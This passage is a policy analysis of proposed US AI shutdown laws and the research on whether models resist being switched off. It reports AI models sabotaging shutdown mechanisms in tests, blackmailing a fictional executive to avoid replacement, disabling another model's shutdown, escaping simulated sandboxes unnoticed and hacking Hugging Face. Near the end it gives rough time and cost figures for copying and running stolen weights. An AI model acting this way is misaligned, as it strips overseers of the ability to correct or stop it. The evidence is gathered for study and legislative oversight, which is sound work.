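If the company sells nothing, it isn't covered, however capable the model is. If it sells other large models, it is covered because of them, and must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That phrase could include every large model the company has, whether or not outsiders can use it. But the company could argue that its duties extend only to technology it offers to others and earns money from, since that is the technology described in the definition of a covered entity. The press release supports the company's reading,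 since it refers to incidents in which a "deployed AI model" goes wrong.

The July incident raises the same question, because an unreleased research model did most of the hacking. On the narrow reading, an emergency order could have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells that played a small part, while leaving the research model running.

### An expensive but ordinary mistake

Suppose a medical supplier's AI agent is told to order 2,000 boxes of gloves but orders 2,000 pallets, a mistake that costs $3 million. A clerk notices when the first truck arrives and stops the agent with one click.

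The loss is far below $100 million, so the clause on death and damage does not apply. The loss-of-control clause has no such minimum, and whether it applies depends on what counts as a "goal". If the goal was to restock the warehouse, the agent was still pursuing it and got the quantity wrong, so there was no loss of control. But the agent also acted against an instruction, and a regulator might regard medical supplies as a "high-stakes context", a term the bill does not define.

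The more sensible reading is that the bill's examples only illustrate what pursuing a wrong goal looks like. An ordinary error then counts only if it kills ten people or costs $100 million, which also gives the damage clause a purpose. This distinction would be difficult to apply, though, because engineers have to infer a model's goal from its behaviour, and a wrong goal and a misunderstood instruction can produce the same behaviour. A cautious developer with millions of agents in use would probably report the doubtful cases, and CISA would have to find the serious ones among them.

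If an agent at a brokerage lost $150 million in a minute of bad trades and then stopped, the loss would be a covered incident even though nothing remained to shut down. The proportionality requirement should prevent a pointless shutdown order, but the report would still be due.

### How the sponsors describe the bill

According to the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the government could order the shutdown of a system "that can cause catastrophic harm." In the same release, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) refers to models that the government "deems too dangerous."

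These descriptions are wrong about the trigger, because the Secretary may give an order only after determining that an incident has occurred. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* describes the trigger correctly. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take, but not in its passage on government orders.

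The power is therefore narrower than the sponsors suggest, because it would not cover a dangerous model that has not yet done anything. It is also broader, because it would cover a model that concealed one harmless action from a monitor, even if no catastrophe was expected.

The June directive concerned a possible way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Lieu's bill would probably not have authorised an order in that case because, on the public evidence, no covered incident had occurred. Yet the press release presents the bill as addressing the problems behind both of that summer's events.

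The government might argue that a criminal who gets past the safeguards gives the model a goal its developer did not intend. The definition refers to goals that "the developer or operator" did not intend, and it is unclear whether a goal counts if only one of them did not intend it. If it does, almost any customer who broke the terms of service could cause a loss-of-control scenario.

### Who should decide?

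A Cabinet member, whom the President can dismiss, would issue any emergency order after consulting two other presidential appointees. No independent expert would have to confirm the facts. Rozenshtein made a similar objection to the June directive. Lieu's bill answers part of that objection by naming the official who decides, requiring a report to Congress and allowing an appeal. But the loss-of-control definition is so broad that most large developers will eventually have an event that arguably meets it, so an official who wanted to punish a company would soon have a pretext.

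Supporters can reply that the government has already shut down two models without any such law. Congress may therefore be choosing between a power with some limits and an improvised one with almost none. In the press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI urges Congress to act before "a crisis forces the question." That is a good reason to legislate, but it doesn't justify such a broad definition. Congress could narrow the definition and still keep the shutdown power.

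There is precedent for making companies obey an order first and appeal afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, without a prior hearing. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and had to receive an answer within five days, the same period as in Lieu's bill. But the Court relied partly on the law's fairly specific criteria for closing a mine. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" is much vaguer, so a company could also cite *Hodel* to challenge an order based on it.

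A company might also argue that an order to shut down a model violates freedom of speech. The law on this is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

The German broadcaster DW raises the opposite concern, that the act would still rely on the cooperation of companies driven by profit. The power to inspect and the daily fines partly address this. However, the act requires a check only after an order, which is too late to learn that a switch doesn't work. DW also reports that six lawmakers from both parties have proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, by auditors whom a new Commerce Department official would accredit. If the audits included shutdown drills, they could find a faulty switch in advance, and the auditors could supply some of the independent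 evidence that Lieu's bill lacks.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network responds in the press release to the complaint that such rules slow companies down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says, arguing that customers will trust agents that developers can reliably stop. But if customers strongly preferred agents with reliable switches, companies would have a commercial reason to build them without a law. The case for requiring switches by law is stronger where the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, as it did at Hugging Face.

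### Kennedy leaves the switch with the company

John Kennedy's *AI Emergency Button Act* avoids political abuse by not giving the government control of the switch. The Express Tribune reports that Kennedy described the bill's requirements as applying to models that are sold. The bill would therefore not cover models that developers use only internally, and it might not cover open-weight models that companies give away.

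Kennedy did not describe any event that would require a company to use its switch, so his law would not have changed OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its agents continue. Lieu's bill would also have left that decision to OpenAI, at least until the government found out, but it would have required a report.

The company has a clear advantage over a government department because it knows its own systems and can act within minutes. Congress could keep that advantage by requiring companies to write down in advance what would make them stop a model, and holding them to it. California's legislature passed a version of this requirement in 2024.

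### Hawley and Blumenthal would test first

The U.S. Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, S. 2938, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, even if no incident has occurred. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers who released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas Lieu's bill sets only maximum fines.

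The department's experts would try to make each system misbehave, using methods at least as good as those of real attackers, and would recommend ways to contain it. The bill counts publishing a system as open source as "deploying" it, so it would apply to open-weight models before anyone has downloaded them, which is the only time a government can do much about them.

But the bill does not require systems to pass the tests. A developer that took part and supplied the requested materials could release its system even if the tests went badly. The Energy Secretary could not order anyone to shut down a model. The programme would mainly produce evidence for Congress, including a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and options for dealing with superintelligence, among them "potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

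S. 2938 and Lieu's bill would work better together than alone. The Secretary could use test results to identify which models needed watching, and an order could stop one that later went wrong. But neither bill as written lets an official act on a bad test result.

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has two cosponsors, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A much longer draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has sections on the same evaluation programme and others on making developers liable for harm.

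### California required a shutdown plan, then dropped it

California came close to enacting a shutdown law in August 2024, two years before Lieu's bill, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any modified versions, so long as the developer controlled them. The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train.

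SB 1047 explicitly covered training runs and models that a developer used only internally, two of the points on which Lieu's bill is unclear or silent. Developers would have had to describe in writing the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to cut off a customer who was training or running a model on their machines. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, but the state's Attorney General could have gone to court.

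Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that requiring a kill switch would discourage people from building on open models, because the programs they relied on might disappear. The bill addressed most of this concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control, which excluded copies that others had downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill. Supporters of SB 1047 replied that a high threshold spares start-ups and university laboratories, and that the companies that spend the most develop the most capable models first. Both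 points are true, and they support a threshold that regulators revise often, as Lieu's bill allows.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. It has no requirements for shutdown or for computing clusters. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Lieu's bill has the same 15-day deadline but not the 24-hour one.

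SB 53 also has a more careful exception for testing. When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the incident is exempt only if it happened in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. Deception during a test of hacking skill, for example, would not be exempt unless the testers had set out to provoke it. Congress could borrow this wording for the kill-switch bill. Lieu's bill would not override SB 53, so a large developer in California would have to comply with both. However, the broader Senate draft under negotiation in September would replace state AI laws.

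### Montana protects the right to compute

By contrast, Montana's *Right to Compute Act*, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits the government's power to restrict computing. It treats the private use of computers as part of the rights to property and free expression. State and local authorities may restrict lawful use only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana official who wanted to close a data centre because of an AI system would have to meet that test. The official could probably justify a closure to stop an attack on a hospital, but probably not a precautionary one based on a general fear of superintelligence.

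The bill originally also required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as power plants, to have a way to disable the AI and return control to people. The final law requires only a risk-management policy that takes account of recognised standards. It would not block Lieu's bill, because a valid federal order overrides state law.

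## Do AI systems resist being switched off?

Lieu told the public that powerful AI systems could "even resist human intervention," and his bill's list of incidents begins with sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down. His phrase could mean that a model resists in a test staged by researchers, that it resists while working for real users, or that it resists successfully and its operators cannot stop it. Nearly all the experiments are staged tests. A model that resists in one of them might not resist in real use, or might try and fail.

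### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems built for very different purposes would tend to protect themselves, even if nobody programmed them to. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because many different final goals converge on the same useful means, such as survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates Omohundro's point with a coffee-fetching robot.

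Nate Soares and three colleagues turned the argument into a design problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four things they required of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
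- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

A chatbot that stops on command meets part of the first requirement and perhaps none of the others. Soares and his colleagues looked for a way to adjust a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise work normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this work was a system that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no incentive to disable the switch or to repair it if it breaks.

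Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that survival would help a system achieve many goals, considered one at a time. But a system may have several goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, can give it a reason to accept shutdown. Nobody can predict what it will do without knowing those other goals and how much weight it gives each one. Resistance is even harder to predict in the catastrophes that worry legislators, because a disaster for humanity would also ruin many of the things a system might be working towards. A system with such goals would have a reason to stop when people warned it. Predicting resistance even then requires assuming that the system gives human welfare little or no weight, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not establish this.

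Some researchers have tried to make the argument mathematical. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that a system is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that fit its training. Shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on can leave many open, so they could construct new situations in which most of these goals favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption because it implies that training teaches a system nothing about new situations. In his example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of pet snake would probably not steal a rarer kind either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem, that knowing what most possible sets of values would favour reveals little about a system with one particular set.

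These objections weaken the argument as a prediction about AI in general, but much less so for a system that has one task and no instructions about stopping. Shutdown prevents such a system from finishing its task, and the best-known experiments put models in roughly this position.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it immediately without consulting the person in charge, propose it and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is uncertain what would.

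Suppose the furniture company's agent is deciding whether to merge customer records that look like duplicates. With probability 0.9 the merge is worth +10 to the company, and otherwise it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who always decides correctly, only good merges go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average. The extra 2 is the value of the manager's veto, which prevents a loss of 20 one time in ten.

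Real managers make mistakes, so suppose this one makes the wrong decision with probability e, either blocking a good merger or allowing a bad one. Waiting for her is then worth 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e, which exceeds the 7 from bypassing her only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 7.9, so the agent should wait. If she errs three times in ten, waiting is worth only 5.7, and the agent would serve the company better by bypassing her.

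The result depends heavily on how confident the agent is. The table keeps the same gains and losses but changes the probability that the merger is good.

| Probability that the merger is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The agent gains by waiting if the manager's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 − 13e | below 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | below 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | below 2% |
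| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

An agent that is certain gains nothing from supervision, even if it is wrong to be certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. When they allow for mistakes, they assume that people err more often when little is at stake, whereas the calculation above uses one fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

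A machine should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem of resistance to shutdown by making a machine completely unsure what people want, because such a machine is not much use to them.

The game shows that it can be rational for a capable machine to accept an off-switch, even without a special rule forcing it to. But it assumes that the machine's goal is the person's benefit. If the furniture company's agent only maximised the number of records it merged, it would gain nothing from the manager's veto. The game also has only one round, and the manager's decision is the agent's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the agent could learn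 more some other way, it might disable the switch first, then learn more and decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that the machine can have new reasons to disable its switch when it and the person each see only part of the situation. This is normal for an agent that has read thousands of records its manager has never opened.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley does not assume that the agent shares people's goals. Many existing programs are easy to design this way. MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, has no information about being switched off and no way to influence it. The problem arises for agents that have information about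 the button and can influence it.

His first theorem is that, under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it unpressed. Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 100 and shutting down at 40, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 70 to the agent, while reducing the chance to 10 per cent is worth 94. If the two values were swapped, the agent would try to get someone to press the button, which is also a problem because it might misbehave to do so.

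Thornley's second theorem suggests that it is hard to design an agent that doesn't care whether the button is pressed, because an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often prefer one or the other. According to his third theorem, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it cares about the distant future, the more it will give up now to control the button later. The agent in the example would give up as much as 24 to interfere. Patience also makes an agent good at long projects, so developers have a commercial reason to build the kind of agent that worries Thornley.

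Thornley uses the theorems to search for a solution, because an agent that violates one of their conditions might be safe. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well in both short and long runs, but would not care which it got. As Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can delay its own shutdown by moving onto a button. The trained agents chose almost at random between short and long runs, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

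Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of useful work. If a longer run would let the agent collect a hundred more coins, an agent trained in this way still forgoes the longer run about half the time. He also thinks the first theorem leaves out the effect of a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing could do harm. Whether Thornley's remedy is worth the lost work depends partly on how often real systems resist requests to stop, which experiments can measure.

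### Palisade's test and Google DeepMind's objection

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. A model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it receives a notice that its next request will shut down the machine it is running on. The model can let that happen, or it can interfere with the shutdown mechanism and finish the problems. In the first tests, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

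Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade later extended the experiment to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction to comply. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI.

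Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from July 2025, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look through the computer's files, so their failure rates are not rates of sabotage.

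| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied with the clearest instructions in all 500 runs. If Gemini had a drive to survive, it should have resisted when threatened with being wiped, and it should have resisted shutdown as much after finishing its work as halfway through. Its written reasoning treated the notice as part of a puzzle in a third of the failures in the original version, and in 89 per cent of the much smaller number of failures after an advance warning. The researchers concluded that the test showed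 a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and gave little evidence of models pursuing their own agenda.

Palisade replied that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation. As Futurism reported, Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but often did not end it, and Palisade warned that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions." Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under an order that gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad gives 2 per cent for Grok 4 under the same wording. The figures probably differ because Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), and each figure comes from a different position.

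DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clearer instructions in their own version of the test and found them less effective than DeepMind's. This difference explains much of the disagreement, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because a company that uses an agent will not run a thousand trials to find the wording that makes it stop.

The DeepMind results are strong evidence against a survival drive in these models. They are weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which does not depend on one. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, saying that models which kept working because shutdown would stop them from finishing had reasoned as the theory predicts, until a firmer instruction overrode that reasoning. Another reader replied that a goal given in a prompt is far less worrying than one acquired in training, because the person writing the prompt can also add a limit. In 2025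 it was still unclear whether such limits would keep working as models became more capable.

### The threat of replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79.

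An unfinished task can't fully explain these results. Most models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no particular goal and told them that their replacement would have the same priorities. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that losing them would hurt the company, or doubted the emails' description of the new model. Anthropic could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a preference for survival, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

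The scenario was also very contrived. The researchers had shown the model the executive's secret and left it few other ways to prevent the replacement. A model could have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next scene. But one result counts against this explanation, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test.

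Sanders was probably referring to this study when he told the Senate in February 2026 that AI could already "even blackmail." The models wrote the threats, but the victim was fictional, and Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible." The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the ability it claimed to, whether it covered all of that ability, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the third question. The reviewers found the evidence weak even though they chose studies partly for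 their influence, which probably favoured striking results. But they warn that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to run responsibly, so weak evidence does not mean low risk.

### What newer models do when someone tells them to stop

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with before (Fortune, 2026). Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. That matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that scheming and sabotage fell almost to nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use in their prompts. In a later Fortune report (2026), the Berkeley and Santa Cruz team suggested that the models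 might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Such behavior could cause trouble for companies that use one model to supervise another.

The largest of the newer tests, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and recorded what seven models did next. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 sessions of real developers at work. Testing each model with six kinds of request at ten positions in each recording made 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator.

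With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on the first benchmark, 3.6 per cent on the second, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, on which agents work through a computer's command line. The researchers also ran versions without the check, and planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working.

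| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

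Gemini obeyed nearly every genuine request to stop, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. Anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could halt it, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that runs part of a hospital. Fable 5 often kept working when it could not check who was asking, but it almost never stopped for a fake request, and it obeyed every genuine one when it had a way to check. A legislator who asks only whether a model stops when told to would rate Gemini above Fable 5 in the version without signatures, and would miss why they differed. The three models that failed most often when they could check are all open-weight models from Chinese developers, which Lieu's bill does not cover.

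Very little of this was sabotage. On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command in their task. Some gave reasons, such as doubt about the request or a wish to finish. When warned that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, Kimi treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures are harder to excuse, because they came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine.

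The rates are much lower than in Palisade's tests, but this doesn't show that models have become safer. Palisade gave models a chance to tamper with the shutdown mechanism, while Biyani and colleagues only asked them to stop and blocked any further commands. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would get a perfect score. The test also covers only tasks that people assigned, so it doesn't measure what a model would do for a goal it had picked up in training.

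These tests also differ from the switches in the US bills because Biyani and colleagues sent the request to the model as text and relied on the model to act on it. But a company can end a run from outside, whatever the model outputs. Resistance is then dangerous mainly if the system can reach the controls, or hide what it is doing so that nobody thinks to use them.

### Can people still see what a model is doing?

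The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another, reading both its actions and its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

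Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model in the tests managed only problems that take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes. Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

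The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all of them. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it was following instructions. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The test therefore measured ability under favourable conditions and did not show that the model wanted to escape.

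OpenAI expects the trend to continue, with more capable models being harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers used these two abilities as rough stand-ins for monitorability. The finding is more credible because it is awkward for OpenAI, which has relied on this kind of monitoring itself.

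### How well the evidence fits legislators' words

Staged tests support Lieu's statement that systems could "even resist human intervention." Several models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in experiments, some after being told not to. The statement would be more accurate if it mentioned that this happened in tests and that clear instructions greatly reduced it in most models.

There is much less evidence from real use. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's position in December 2025 was that no model had yet spontaneously tried to copy itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ignored other limits, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any that tried to stop staff from ending its run. This is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI had missed much of what those agents were doing, and an attempt to avoid shutdown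 could be just as easy to miss.

Kennedy fears a model beyond effective human control, which would require successful resistance, and no experiment has shown that. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. AISI's December results are a reason to repeat that assessment with newer models, since evading a monitor is one of those abilities. But escaping the weakest simulated sandbox is much easier than preventing a company's staff from cutting off the computers a model runs on.

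Ordinary failures to stop could cause a practical problem for Lieu's bill before any of this happens. If a developer's customers told agents to stop a million times a day, and the agents carried on in 0.3 per cent of cases, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Terminal-Bench 2, there would be 3,000 failures a day. Most would be harmless and would end as soon as someone closed the program. But the bill makes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction a reportable incident even if it does no damage, so a court would have to decide whether an agent that finishes editing a file after being told to stop has interfered with the instruction.

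## Can a running AI system be stopped, and at what cost?

When an agent ignores a request to stop, its operator can still end the program from outside, disconnect the machine or cut the power. How well this works depends mostly on where the model runs and who else has a copy. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable." He called doing the same worldwide "almost impossible."

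Most systems fall between these extremes. The table lists systems from easiest to hardest to stop. The times are rough estimates, based where possible on the events of 2026.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Time needed | What could defeat the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one data centre | The developer, or whoever controls the power and network | Minutes to hours | Nobody notices the problem, or nobody decides to act |
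| In several regions, or inside the developer's own company | The developer | Hours to days | Automatic restarts; a forgotten copy |
| In customers' products | The developer for the model, the customer for everything else | Minutes for the model, longer for the rest | Jobs already under way; a second model that takes over |
| On a thief's machines | Cloud companies, police and intelligence agencies | Weeks or more, if ever | Hidden hardware; a country that won't cooperate |
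| Anywhere, from openly published weights | Each owner of a copy | No realistic time for all copies | Nobody has a list of the copies |
| On machines it has spread to by itself | Many companies and governments together | Unknown | New copies appear faster than people remove them |

### On the developer's servers

A developer that hosts its model can refuse all requests or end the programs that run the model. Anthropic needed only hours to withdraw two models worldwide in June. Vermeer thinks that if the software controls fail, cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough.

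*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article against Lieu's bill, describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster in July, though the article calls such scenarios science fiction. A changed password defeats only a switch that depends on the machines it has to stop, and an electrician can still open a circuit breaker. A developer should therefore keep its shutdown controls on separate equipment that its agents cannot reach, and keep the building's power controls off the network those agents use.

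Large services rarely depend on one data centre. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for the financial technology industry, explains that firms design them to survive the loss of one. Traffic moves to another region, backup machines start, and software restarts programs that have stopped. If five regions share the traffic equally and one closes, each of the other four handles only 25 per cent more. A minister who closed a British data centre under Sobel's clause might slow a system down without stopping it.

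The developer can stop the system in every region because it controls the software that distributes the work. It must first turn off automatic restarts and know where every copy is. Copies used for research and testing are the easiest to lose track of. In July, OpenAI took ten days to account for every version of its research model. A government could hardly have done it faster, because only the company knew where to look.

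### In products that customers have built

Once a customer connects a model to its own systems, the developer controls only part of the combined system. Suppose a bank's agent has scheduled 400 payments for the evening, and the developer withdraws the model at noon. The agent can't schedule more, but the bank's ordinary software will still send the 400 unless someone at the bank freezes the queue. If the bank has set up another company's model as a backup, the agent may keep running on that model.

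A-Team Insight recommends that firms know in advance which data each AI system can read, which tools it can use and which business processes it can affect. They can then cancel its credentials, freeze its queues and block its tools without shutting down anything else. Without this preparation, firms may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down equipment that many other services need.

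Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School had this kind of system in mind when he told Hall that a kill switch is "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade an AI system. He thinks companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making one work. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls the idea of a single switch "reductive" because so many technologies are interconnected.

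Kahana and Baker are right that no single act stops everything at the bank. Their point applies less to a model on its developer's servers, which one company can stop. Vermeer's unplugged cable and Baker's web of technologies describe different systems, so a legislator who hears only one of these experts could be too confident or too gloomy about shutting AI down.

### After someone steals the weights

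If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief can copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 13 minutes. Few companies could notice the theft, understand it and react in that time. But they can slow a theft by limiting beforehand how fast data may leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same weights would take more than nine days.

The thief then needs enough specialised chips to hold the whole file in memory, or the model will run too slowly to be useful. At 80 gigabytes per chip, that takes at least 13 chips, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Newer chips hold more, and engineers can compress the weights with some loss of quality. Running one copy on 16 chips rented at $2 an hour each costs $32 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

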